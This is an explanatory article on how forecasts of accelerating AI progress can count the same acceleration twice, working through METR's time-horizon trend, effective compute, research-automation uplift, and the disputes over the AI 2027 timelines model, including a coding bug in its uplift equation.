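# Double counting in forecasts of accelerating AI progress

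## What do forecasts of AI progress extrapolate?

Forecasters often give more than one reason for AI progress to speed up. For example, AI systems take over part of AI research, and the measured trend in their capabilities may bend upward on its own. If both reasons rest on the same cause or evidence, a forecast that includes both counts the same acceleration twice and predicts milestones, such as the full automation of coding, too early.

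Forecasters have extrapolated several quantities, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reviews the main ones in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Revenue is the crudest. Frontier AI companies took in about $20 billion a year at the end of 2025, and if their revenue kept growing about 4.1-fold annually, it would reach $100 trillion a year around the end of 2031. An older approach estimates how much computation it would take to match the human brain and when developers will have that much. The AI Futures Project prefers to extrapolate a benchmark trend, and uses the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in March 2025. The group's earlier forecast, the AI 2027 model, used the same trend and is at the centre of the dispute over double counting.

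### How METR measures a time horizon

The time horizon of an AI system is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled human would need. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposed it as a way to express AI capability in human terms. It measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the system works. An agent that succeeds at a two-hour task typically finishes in a fraction of that time.

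METR describes its procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt self-contained tasks that a program can score. For most tasks, the human time is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts; for the rest, METR uses estimates. METR then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve that gives the agent's probability of success as a function of human time. The probability is 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and b is the steepness of the curve. It is one half when t = h. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which (t/h)^b equals one quarter, so with b = 1 it is a quarter as long as the 50% horizon.

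The fitted curve is smoother than the results it is fitted to. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes at the time, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded on every run for roughly a third of the tasks, failed on every run for another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The human times come from METR's contractors, who start each task without prior context, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire two hours. Someone who already knows the project might need far less time.

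How far benchmark horizons carry over to real work is a live argument. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI and arrived at 80% horizons of about 16 minutes and nine minutes on real research tasks. Horizons inferred from benchmark scores were 33 and 41 times as long. (The 16 minutes already include an upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools.)

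### One chart, several doubling times

In the first version of the paper, from March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes, and the horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster in 2024. In January, METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks, named the result Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1), and recomputed the trend for several periods.

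| Window of the fit | Doubling time, old tasks (TH1) | Doubling time, new tasks (TH1.1) |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, with old values for models before 2023 |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

These differences become large as they compound. A doubling time of 196 days multiplies the horizon by 3.6 in a year, one of 131 days by 6.9, and one of 89 days by 17. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes on the new tasks, and five more doublings would bring that to about 170 hours, roughly a month of full-time work. That would take 2.7 years at the slowest rate, 1.8 at the middle one and 1.2 at the fastest. The choice of a starting year for the fit therefore moves the date by a year and a half, even without any proposed mechanism for acceleration.

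Some of the apparent speed-up comes from the change in tasks. For the period from 2023, the doubling time fell by a fifth between the two columns, although both cover mostly the same models. Two versions of GPT-4 scored 35% and 57% lower on the new set than on the old one, while GPT-5 scored 55% higher, which makes the fitted trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

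The scale is weakest at the long end. TH1.1 contains 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had human timings for only five of them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models already solve most of it. Since May 2026, METR's tracker has carried a warning that values above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes how she extended the long-run trend to the end of the year in January 2026, got somewhat less than 20 hours, and raised her median to 24 in case the faster recent rate held. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. Her forecast already looked too low to her, but an interval that wide makes it hard to tell a slow trend from a fast one.

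METR has since rebuilt the measurement, in an update published on 20 November 2026 as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months and a horizon of about a working week for recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That doubling time is close to the four months that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project took as the recent rate in December 2025. But at about 110 days, it is longer than the 89 days METR computed in January, so the published figures, in date order, show both acceleration and deceleration that partly reflect changes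 in the window and task set.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, reruns METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human timings included. The doubling time changes by less than 10% in every variant, while a systematic timing error as large as the spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is because an error that changes all the timings by the same factor shifts the trend line without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. METR may have introduced such an error by assigning its stronger professionals to the harder tasks, an obvious possibility that ErnestScribbler could not test.

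### Effective compute and uplift

METR's chart has dates on its horizontal axis, but the passing of time does not make an AI model more capable. Forecasters who want to include the causes of progress replace the date with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. Software efficiency is how much capability a given amount of compute yields, relative to a base year. If a new training method reaches the same capability with half the compute, software efficiency has doubled.

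Thomas Kwa's note for METR, *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), supplies convenient numbers. Kwa assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year and that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year in January 2026, so effective compute grows 13-fold. Put that beside a doubling time of 131 days, or 2.8 doublings a year, and each doubling of the time horizon costs about a 2.5-fold increase in effective compute. (The combination is only an illustration; Kwa's model makes no use of time horizons.)

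Research automation means that AI systems do part or all of the work of AI research and development. It is well under way but uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that the company's agents complete on their own at 46% in October 2026, up from 23% in March. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. Forecasters are interested in the feedback loop that automation closes, which Davidson describes in *Updates from METR report* (2026). More capable models supply more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces more capable models.

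Uplift is the factor by which AI help speeds up AI software research, with 1 meaning no help. Forecasters also use the word more narrowly, for the speed-up of the researchers' own labour, and the two can differ widely. In Kwa's model, if AI can do a fraction f of the tasks and people concentrate on the rest, labour speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − f). Automating half of the tasks doubles the speed of labour, and automating 90% multiplies it by 10. But research also needs compute for experiments, so research output is multiplied only by the labour factor raised to a power α. If α is 0.25, which is within Kwa's range, doubling the labour raises research output by 19%.

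Suppose that uplift in the full sense reaches 2 and doubles the growth rate of software efficiency, ignoring that further improvements tend to get harder to find. Efficiency then grows 25-fold a year instead of fivefold, effective compute grows 65-fold instead of 13-fold, and the doubling time of the horizon falls from 131 days to about 81. Each doubling still requires the same 2.5-fold increase in effective compute. The trend therefore bends upward when plotted against time but stays straight when plotted against effective compute, so a claim that growth is speeding up means little unless it specifies which of the two is on the horizontal axis.

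### Exponential, superexponential, subexponential

Growth is exponential when every doubling takes the same time, superexponential when each takes less time than the one before, and subexponential when each takes more. In every row below, the first doubling takes 130 days, and the length of each later doubling either stays the same or changes by 10% from the one before.

| Growth in calendar time | Days for five successive doublings | Total |
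|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 130, 130, 130, 130, 130 | 650 |
| Superexponential | 130, 117, 105, 95, 85 | 532 |
| Subexponential | 130, 143, 157, 173, 190 | 794 |

Over five doublings, the three rows differ by only months. They diverge later because the doubling times in the superexponential row form a geometric series with a finite sum, 130 / (1 − 0.9) = 1,300 days, so the horizon would double infinitely many times within about three and a half years. The AI Futures Project regards some version of this as a reason in favour of such a curve, because an AI system that outperforms people at tasks of every length has no finite horizon.

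The same distinction applies in effective compute, where forecasters describe the curve by a doubling difficulty growth factor, d. This is the increase in effective compute needed to double the time horizon, measured in powers of ten, divided by the increase needed for the previous doubling. If one doubling needs a 2.5-fold increase, or 0.40 powers of ten, then with d = 0.9 the next needs 0.36, or a 2.3-fold increase, and the one after that needs 0.32. Growth is exponential if d is 1 and subexponential if d is above 1.

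METR fits an exponential in calendar time. For models released between early 2019 and March 2025, the exponential fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date), and METR rejects an S-shaped curve because it has seen no sign of slowing. Those data don't show what happens at horizons of weeks or months. The shape of the trend also depends on how task difficulty is measured. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that equal multiples of human time are equal steps in difficulty for AI. On 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, they found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and rises steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is then much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases, and a steady gain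 in ability would look like a burst of growth in the time horizon as models passed through the 2-to-30-minute range.

### From parameter guesses to a date

To turn a trend into a date, a forecaster has to choose a milestone. The AI Futures Project has used two for coding. The Superhuman Coder of the AI 2027 model is an AI that works autonomously and is as productive as an AI project with 30 times as many coders, all as good as its best one and working 30 times as fast. For a project with 100 coders, that means 3,000 top coders at 30 times the speed. The Automated Coder of the later AI Futures Model has to replace all of a project's coders, so that the project would go as fast with the AI and no human coders as with its human coders and no AI. This is a lower bar, so a forecast date for one milestone can't be used for the other. Neither definition specifies a time horizon, so forecasters have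 to guess which horizon corresponds to each milestone. Kokotajlo, in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, leaves open whether a one-month horizon at 80% success is enough or whether it would have to be a hundred years.

A Monte Carlo simulation shows how uncertainty in such guesses affects the forecast date. The forecaster gives each uncertain parameter a range of values, and the computer repeatedly draws one value from each range and calculates the resulting date. In a simple example, the starting horizon is 320 minutes, the doubling time is 89, 131 or 196 days, and the required horizon is a working month (five doublings) or a working year of 2,000 hours (about eight and a half). If all six combinations are equally likely, the milestone arrives after 1.2, 1.8, 2.1, 2.7, 3.1 or 4.6 years, with a median of about 2.4. Real models draw from continuous ranges and have more parameters, eight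 in Kwa's and 33 in the AI Futures Model, but they work on the same principle. Their distributions tend to have a long tail of late dates. For example, the AI Futures Model, run with the parameters of Eli Lifland, one of its builders, put the median for the Automated Coder in late 2030 and the 90th percentile in 2062.

The spread of results across runs reflects uncertainty about the parameters within one set of equations. Kwa draws his underlying assumptions independently, whereas the AI Futures Project makes some of its parameters rise and fall together, such as those for how quickly AI improves at coding and at choosing research directions. Neither method reveals a mistake in the equations. If the equations include the same acceleration twice, every run does too, and the whole distribution moves earlier without getting wider.

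## What is double counting in such a forecast?

Forecasters can't tell from a simulation whether a model counts the same acceleration twice, so they have to examine the reasons behind each term. Double counting can enter a model in three ways. In double counting of causes, two terms stand for the same process. In double counting of evidence, the forecaster uses one observation to set two parameters as if it were two observations. In double counting through the baseline, the forecaster adds a driver to a trend whose measured rate already includes it. Any of these can occur without the others, and each needs its own correction.

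### Causes, evidence and baselines

A model might have one term for AI systems speeding up research and another for each doubling of the time horizon being easier than the last. If the forecaster expects easier doublings because AI agents will write training tasks for their successors, the model counts that automation twice, because writing training tasks is part of the research covered by the first term. Having separate evidence for each term, such as a survey of engineers for one and a benchmark for the other, doesn't remove the overlap. The forecaster has to drop one term or narrow it until the two describe different work.

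For a graph on the AI 2027 website, the AI Futures Project intended each doubling of the time horizon to take 15% less time than the one before. The superexponential case of its timelines model used 10%, with a separate term for automation. In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025), the group describes the higher percentage as a crude way to account for automation in a curve that had no term for it. The graph therefore counts automation only once, but a forecaster who used its 15% and also added a separate term for automation would be double counting.

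The model's write-up shows how one observation can affect two parameters. In METR's first report, the horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019 but every three and a half months since 2024. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) weighed the faster figure with others to set the present doubling time at a median of 4.5 months. It also cited the contrast between the two figures as a reason to expect further shortening, which Lifland considered 45% likely and Jurkovic 40%. Ten doublings at a steady seven months each take 70 months. They take 45 months if each takes 4.5 months, and 46 if the first takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. With both changes, they take 29 months.

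The 29 months aren't necessarily wrong. A curve that bends upward has a short doubling time now and shorter ones later, so a forecaster may estimate both numbers from the same data, provided they fit them together. A joint fit allows for the possibility that growth jumped once, in 2024, to a new steady rate, in which case the present doubling time is short but later ones don't shrink. A forecaster who sets the two numbers separately can end up treating the same data as full evidence for both the jump and the bend. Lifland and Jurkovic also had a conceptual reason to expect a bend, so their case for it did not rest on this observation alone. The causes may well be distinct here, and the forecaster can keep both terms, but they have to change how much the single observation contributes to each.

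Compute is the clearest example of the baseline form. Growth in training compute is one reason the time horizon has been doubling. A forecaster who extends the measured trend and then adds extra progress for new data centres counts those data centres twice, unless they make compute grow faster than it did while METR was measuring.

The AI 2027 model had a small error of this kind. It applied a starting uplift of 1.1 to the rate of progress in 2024, but the AI Futures Project later estimated that AI was already speeding up research by a factor of roughly 1.03 to 1.08 that year. Relative to the 2024 rate, an uplift of 1.1 therefore adds between 2% and 7%, not 10%. Dividing the uplift by whatever uplift the baseline already contains corrects the error.

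That correction matters more when the baseline is recent, because the measured rate is then likely to include more AI help. If uplift averaged 1.4 over the period in which a forecaster measured the trend, an uplift of 2 would speed up research by a factor of 1.43 relative to the trend. Forecasters still have good reasons to prefer recent data.

### Two sources of the same bend

Overlap is hard to spot because quite different causes draw the same curve on METR's chart. Let h be the logarithm of the time horizon, counted in doublings, and x the logarithm of effective compute, counted in powers of ten. Suppose that the horizon depends only on effective compute, so that h = g(x) for some function g. The rate at which the horizon grows over time is then

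h' = g'(x)·x'

In words, it is the number of doublings per power of ten, multiplied by the powers of ten gained per year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) derives this relation and splits x' into growth in training compute and growth in algorithmic efficiency. With the earlier figures of 1.11 powers of ten (a factor of 13) and 2.8 doublings a year, each power of ten gives 2.5 doublings.

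Acceleration is the change in that rate, which calculus splits into two parts:

h'' = g''(x)·(x')² + g'(x)·x''

The part with g'', the trend term, describes a bend in the relation between compute and horizon. It is positive if each further tenfold increase in compute produces more doublings of the horizon than the last. The part with x'', the growth term, is positive if effective compute grows faster and faster. Research automation contributes to the growth term by speeding up gains in software efficiency, but larger chip budgets and more research staff also contribute to it.

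Suppose that, over one year, the doubling time falls from 131 days to 96, so the horizon goes from 2.8 doublings a year to 3.8. The trend term could account for the whole change, if a tenfold increase in effective compute comes to produce 3.4 doublings instead of 2.5. The growth term could also account for all of it, if effective compute goes from growing 13-fold a year to growing 33-fold. So could any mixture of the two. Even with perfect measurements, METR's chart could show only their combined effect. A straight line on the chart is ambiguous in the same way, since an upward bend in the relation between compute and horizon could cancel a slowdown in the growth of compute.

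The AI Futures Project's current model keeps the parts separate for this reason. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* lists three corrections to a simple extrapolation of METR's trend. Slower growth of compute and staff would make the growth term negative, and research automation would make it positive. The third, superexponential growth that is "independent from AI R&D automation", belongs to the trend term. In *50* (2026), an AXRP podcast interview, Lifland says he expects investment, chip supply and research staff to grow more slowly within a few years if AI has not automated much by then.

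To divide the sum, a forecaster needs evidence from outside the chart. Whitfill and colleagues looked for it in two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differ greatly in training compute but hardly at all in training methods, so comparing them shows how the horizon responds to compute while algorithms stay fixed. For Llama, they measured horizons on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR normally does, and they inferred other horizons from benchmark scores. After giving each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level, they found that one common slope explained 91% of the remaining variation across 30 data points. The points levelled off a little at the top, possibly because the Llama models all trained on the same amount of text regardless of size. Correcting for that raised the share explained to 95%.

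On that evidence, the trend term is close to zero or slightly negative, though Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is thin. Both families date from 2024, when even the best models had horizons of less than an hour, while the AI Futures Project expects most of the bend at horizons of weeks or months. The study does show that a forecaster can estimate the trend term without using the calendar trend.

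Where a cause belongs also depends on the definition of effective compute. *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* defines it to include every improvement in training methods since a reference year. Suppose a company discovers a better way to train agents on long tasks, and horizons jump. Under this definition, the discovery belongs to the growth term. Another forecaster might count only hardware and general efficiency gains as effective compute. That forecaster would see more horizon doublings per tenfold increase in effective compute and put the discovery in the trend term. Both choices are defensible, but anyone who combines the bend in the trend under the narrower definition with the growth of effective compute under the broader one counts the discovery twice.

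### Ten doublings, counted once and counted twice

An invented example shows how large the error can be. An AI system has a time horizon of two hours, and a milestone requires a horizon of about 2,000 hours, or a working year. That is about ten doublings away. The next doubling will take five months, and each past doubling took 0.9 times as long as the one before. If each future doubling takes r times as long as the one before, ten doublings take 5 × (1 − r^10) / (1 − r) months, or 50 months if r is 1.

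| Treatment of the bend | r | Months for ten doublings | Months for ten more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| Counted once | 0.9 | 32.6 | 11.4 |
| Counted twice | 0.81 | 23.1 | 2.8 |

The time a doubling takes is the effective compute it needs, measured in powers of ten, divided by the speed at which effective compute grows. If the whole bend comes from the trend itself, each doubling needs 0.9 times as much effective compute as the last (d = 0.9), while effective compute grows steadily. If the whole bend comes from automation, each doubling needs the same amount, but effective compute grows 11% faster than during the previous one. If the two contribute equally, the amount needed falls by about 5% with each doubling and growth speeds up by about 5%. All three accounts fit the past equally well and put the milestone 32.6 months away.

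Now suppose the forecaster treats the 0.9 read off the chart as a property of the trend. They then add research automation, and choose its strength so that automation by itself would reproduce the observed bend. Each doubling now needs 0.9 times as much effective compute as the last, and that compute arrives 1.11 times as fast, so the doubling takes 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 times as long. The forecaster therefore predicts the milestone after 23.1 months, which is nine and a half months too early.

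Double counting also exaggerates the bend in a way that makes a forecast look robust to one of its least certain inputs, the horizon required for an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo left open both one month and a hundred years as the required horizon, and these are roughly ten doublings apart, a factor of about a thousand. The last column of the table shows the effect of raising the requirement by ten doublings. This adds more than four years at a constant rate, 11 months with the bend counted once, and less than three months with the bend counted twice. In the AXRP interview, the host, Daniel Filan, suggests that the exact requirement hardly matters once the curve is heading for infinity, and Lifland replies that this depends on how strongly superexponential the curve is.

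A value of 0.81 can also be correct. Suppose automation had no noticeable effect during the period on the chart, so the past bend of 0.9 came entirely from the trend. Suppose also that separate evidence, such as measurements inside AI companies, shows that automation is now starting to shorten each doubling by a further 10%. The two effects then multiply, and 23.1 months is the right answer, because the forecaster has measured each effect separately instead of using the same bend for both. If both effects had been at full strength all along, past doublings would have shrunk by a factor of 0.81 each time instead of 0.9, which the forecaster can check with a backcast.

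Separate evidence can include a forecaster's own judgement. Lifland says that his belief in an eventual bend hardly depends on the speed-up seen so far, and that fitting the size of the bend to that speed-up feels "a bit cheating". He relied partly on his own judgement of how much harder it is to go from one task length to another, which he made without looking at what it implied for the model. He still gives some weight to how well the result fits the past. This approach reduces the overlap in evidence, but it makes a sensitive parameter depend on intuition.

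### Drivers that strengthen each other

Two drivers can also make each other stronger, and this interaction is easy to confuse with overlap. In the version of the example where 0.81 is correct, automation makes effective compute grow 11% faster with each doubling, so the growth rate doubles after six to seven doublings. With automation alone, that takes about 25 months. The bend in the trend brings forward the effect of automation by making the doublings come sooner, so with both drivers, effective compute is growing twice as fast after about 20 months.

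Automation also affects the trend term, which contains the square of x'. If automation doubles the growth rate of effective compute, the same bend in g produces four times as much acceleration in calendar time, because each change in slope is twice as large and happens in half the time. Including both drivers is not double counting, because they are different processes and each would operate without the other. A forecaster who drops one because both make the curve bend upward gets 32.6 months instead of the correct 23.1, an error as large as that from counting one bend twice.

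The effects on the date also don't have to add up. Each driver alone saves 17.4 of the 50 months, but together they save 26.9, not 34.9, because once one driver has shortened a doubling, the other has less time left to cut. So a combined effect smaller than the sum of the separate effects is not a sign of overlap. The same question of overlap arises on a larger scale with loops that feed into each other, such as automated software research and automated chip design.

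### Why the split matters when the total is right

A forecaster who counts the bend once and gets 32.6 months still needs to know which cause produced the bend to predict what will happen if circumstances change. The table below compares two changes that take effect immediately. In one, automation stalls, so AI keeps helping researchers as much as it does today but no more. In the other, the growth of training compute halves on a logarithmic scale, from 2.6-fold to 1.6-fold a year, while software efficiency starts from its present fivefold annual growth.

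| Source assigned to the bend | No change | Automation stalls | Compute growth halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend only | 32.6 months | 32.6 | 40.0 |
| Half trend, half automation | 32.6 | 39.9 | 38.6 |
| Automation only | 32.6 | 50.0 | 37.6 |
| Whole bend counted in both | 23.1 | 32.6 | 27.0 |

If the bend belongs to the trend, a stall in automation does not change the forecast, because later doublings still need less effective compute. If automation produced the bend, a stall removes it, and the forecast returns to the constant rate of 50 months. In the last row, a forecaster who has counted the bend twice and then considers a stall gets 32.6 months. This looks like a cautious scenario, but it is the forecast for a bend counted once, and it is more than 17 months too early if automation produced the bend.

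Slower compute growth separates the accounts less, and in the opposite order. It delays the automation-only forecast least, because automated research supplies a rising share of the growth in effective compute and partly makes up for having fewer chips. But these figures assume that software research continues as before when compute grows more slowly, which is optimistic because researchers need compute for their experiments.

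Whitfill and colleagues make the opposite assumption. In their main model, compute for experiments is the only input to algorithmic progress, so halving the growth of compute eventually halves the growth of algorithmic efficiency too. Every doubling would then take twice as long, and the trend-only forecast would go from 32.6 months to 65. When they combined their model, which has no bend, with OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, the forecast date for a one-month horizon at 50% success moved from 2029 to 2033. At 80% success, the delay was seven years. Research labour, whether human or AI, has no effect on progress in this version of the model, so it does not estimate how much of the delay automation could offset.

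## Did the AI 2027 timelines model count the same acceleration twice?

The AI 2027 timelines model partly counted the same acceleration twice. Its authors used METR's faster trend since 2024 to support two separate assumptions, and they added a little AI help to a trend that already included it. It is much harder to show that the model's two accelerating terms represent the same process. The model's biggest outright mistake was a programming bug, though it also made the overlap worse than the authors had intended.

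AI 2027 is a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, a leading AI company has a Superhuman Coder by March 2027, and superintelligence follows within the year. To show that such dates were plausible, the group published a timelines forecast with two models. Most of the dispute concerned the simpler one, which extends METR's time horizon trend. The other, which Lifland trusts more, starts from a benchmark of AI research tasks and adds the estimated time to close the gaps between that benchmark and real work.

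### From a 15-minute horizon to a Superhuman Coder

Lifland and Jurkovic's time horizon model starts in spring 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The median doubling time at the start is 4.5 months. Lifland's median guess was that a Superhuman Coder needs a horizon of ten working years on METR's tasks, which is about 16 doublings away. Jurkovic's was a month and a half, or ten doublings. Lifland chose such a long horizon partly because METR's tasks come with clearer feedback than real work, and because METR times people who are new to the project.

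Each simulation run draws one of three growth patterns. In Lifland's version, every doubling takes equally long in 45% of runs, each takes 10% less time than the one before in another 45%, and each takes 10% more in the remaining 10%. The model then adds about four months for making the system fast and cheap enough to qualify. At Lifland's median values, the total is 77 months if the doubling time stays constant and 41 months if it shrinks.

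These are months of progress at the 2024 pace, which the group later described as effective compute under another name. To convert them into calendar time, the model adds research automation. The simulation moves forward a day at a time, and if s is the share of the distance already covered, the code calculates

uplift = 1.1 × (8.5 / 1.1)^s

pace = (uplift + 1) / 2

The uplift therefore starts at 1.1 and ends at 8.5, Lifland's median guess for a Superhuman Coder. (Jurkovic's was 5.5.) The 1 in the second line is the growth rate of compute, which AI help does not change. The code gives compute and software equal weight on the assumption that software accounted for half of AI progress in 2024. The simulation makes 1.05 days of progress on the first day and 4.75 on the last.

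Automation in this form alone cuts the 77 months to 40, the shrinking doublings alone cut them to 41, and both together cut them to 21. If both described the same process, about 40 months would be right, and the model's forecast would be about 19 months too early. These figures leave out a slowdown in compute and staff growth that the model assumes for the late 2020s, and a deduction of about a month for companies having better models in-house than they have released.

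### Help that the trend already contained

The code does contain the small baseline error mentioned earlier, because it applies the starting uplift of 1.1 to a doubling time that already reflects some AI help.

Lifland and Jurkovic write that the rate of algorithmic progress "starts at 1 in 2025", which would have avoided the double counting, but the model's code starts it at 1.1. Correcting for the uplift that the group later estimated for 2024 adds only one or two months to the forecast at Lifland's median values.

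### What Peter Johnson objected to

Soon after the forecast came out, Peter Johnson ran its code and presented his results to Lifland online. He found that, in runs where each doubling of the horizon took less time than the last, changing the starting horizon from 15 milliseconds to four hours had surprisingly little effect on the arrival dates.

To find out why, he separated the two accelerating terms. He fixed the first doubling time at four months, kept only the runs with shrinking doubling times, and plotted their durations before the code applied any uplift. The shrinking doubling times add up to at most ten times the first, so these runs could take no more than 40 months to reach the required horizon, however long that horizon was. With the model's original range of first doubling times, 2.5 to 9 months, the limit is between 25 and 90 months.

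Research automation then makes the latest possible arrival date even earlier. At the median doubling time, a run in which each doubling is shorter than the last reaches a Superhuman Coder by about the middle of 2027, even if the milestone requires an infinite horizon. Johnson concluded that the two terms together almost entirely determined the headline result, and that the forecasters should have said so prominently. Lifland agreed that the write-up should have featured the possibility of superexponential growth more prominently, and that the model gave unreasonable results for very short starting horizons. He still defended giving such growth a substantial probability.

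Johnson argued that the authors can't cite the faster trend METR had found since 2024 as support for a separate superexponential term, because the model already assumes that AI speeds up research, and that assumption would by itself explain the trend. Johnson added that the model's own source on algorithmic progress, the research institute Epoch AI, showed no acceleration in it.

Lifland replied that a speed-up of research is "clearly a separate dynamic" from a trend that might accelerate even without it, and that there was already some empirical evidence for such an acceleration. Another participant distinguished more precisely between the growth of effective compute and how effective compute relates to the time horizon.

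That is a good answer to a charge of double counting causes. Johnson also made that charge, because he could think of no mechanism for faster progress that compute and efficiency did not already cover. But a bend in the relation between effective compute and horizon only requires long tasks to become relatively easier as AI systems improve, even if neither compute nor efficiency grows faster. It is uncertain whether long tasks do become easier in this way, but if they do, automation is not the reason.

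The reply does not answer Johnson's objection about evidence. Johnson was right on this point, because the empirical evidence Lifland mentioned was the very speed-up in dispute.

But his remark about Epoch AI weakens his own argument. If software progress had not accelerated, automation can't have caused METR's speed-up, so the speed-up can be used as evidence for a bend after all. In that case, the authors' mistake would be assuming that automation had already been speeding up progress. Either way, they could not use the whole speed-up as evidence for one term and leave the other unchanged.

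The forecast's wording made the overlap easy to miss. The original version, *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, defines the parameter behind the 45% with the question "Will doubling times speed up, slow, or stay the same?" The authors didn't add until December 2025 that they meant before taking automation into account. Anyone answering the unqualified question might reasonably include the effect of AI-assisted research in the 45%, and the model would then count it again as uplift. The authors probably didn't do this, because they describe later doublings as taking "less AI progress", which refers to effective compute.

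Their empirical argument didn't keep to that meaning, though, because METR's doubling times are in calendar time. Lifland and Jurkovic also suggested that the recent speed-up might be explained by AI companies scaling up the training of agents. Under the group's definition, a speed-up from that source is evidence of growth in effective compute, not of the bend in the trend that it was meant to support. This doesn't count automation twice, because people could have scaled up agent training without any AI help.

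By December 2025, the group had largely given up the empirical argument. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* says that the recent speed-up "isn't strong evidence" for superexponential growth, and that the case rests more on conceptual arguments about long tasks and about AI systems that outperform people at tasks of any length. The group had also raised its median for the present doubling time from 4.5 months to between 5.5 and 6 months. These changes remove most of the overlap in evidence, but the bend remains at least as important to the group's forecast, since the group now thinks 45% was too low.

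### titotal's critique of the curve

In June 2025, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal, derived the equation that the write-up had described only in words. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, all the doublings together take at most 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite around the start of 2029 even without automation. For 2030, the equation gives a complex number. The 45-month limit doesn't depend on the starting horizon, which explains Johnson's result. titotal accepted that a curve of this kind might serve as an approximation over a short period, but thought that such an unusual curve needed much better support than the write-up gave it. The model also used exactly 10% in every superexponential run, although few of its parameters mattered more.

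The AI Futures Project replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the doubling time. If doublings get easier as AI systems become more capable, they should take longer for a system with a much shorter horizon. Going back from 15 minutes to 15 milliseconds takes about 16 halvings, and the doubling time at that point would be about 24 months instead of 4.5. The horizon would then become infinite after 20 years instead of 45 months.

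This reading of the curve seems right to me, since its authors tie how easy a doubling is to the horizon itself. But it also means the present doubling time and the 10% determine nearly all of the forecast in these runs, and METR's recent data influenced the authors' choice of both.

titotal also objected to the label "exponential" for the runs with constant doublings. Automation speeds those up too, so on a calendar they are superexponential like the rest. The authors had meant exponential in effective compute, and they later added a qualifier.

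### The backcast and the bug

The uplift equation can also be applied to years before 2025, so titotal used it to calculate the pace of AI progress in 2022. With Jurkovic's median values, the result was about 0.6. Since compute contributes a constant 1 to the average, the uplift must have been far below 1, which would mean AI tools were slowing researchers down. But Jurkovic had estimated that chatbots and coding assistants made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster. Titotal calculated that getting an uplift of 1 in 2022 and 1.1 in 2025 from this equation would require lowering the uplift at the Superhuman Coder milestone to 1.17, a very small speedup.

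titotal blamed the equation, which had little justification in the write-up. The AI Futures Project found that it was not the one Lifland had meant to use. The code made the uplift itself grow exponentially, from 1.1 to 8.5. Lifland had meant the part above 1 to do so, from 0.1 to 7.5, on the view that going from a 10% speed-up to 20% is about as hard as going from 20% to 40%. Halfway to the milestone, the intended uplift is the geometric mean of 0.1 and 7.5, plus 1, or 1.87. The code produced 3.06.

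Both versions start and end at the same values, but the code applied far too much AI speedup in between. The table shows how many months each version takes to reach a Superhuman Coder at Lifland's median values, with the same simplifications as before.

| Doublings of the time horizon | No automation | Automation as coded | Automation as intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally long | 77 | 40 | 50 |
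| Each 10% shorter than the last | 41 | 21 | 27 |

In the full simulation, correcting the bug moved the median by about nine months.

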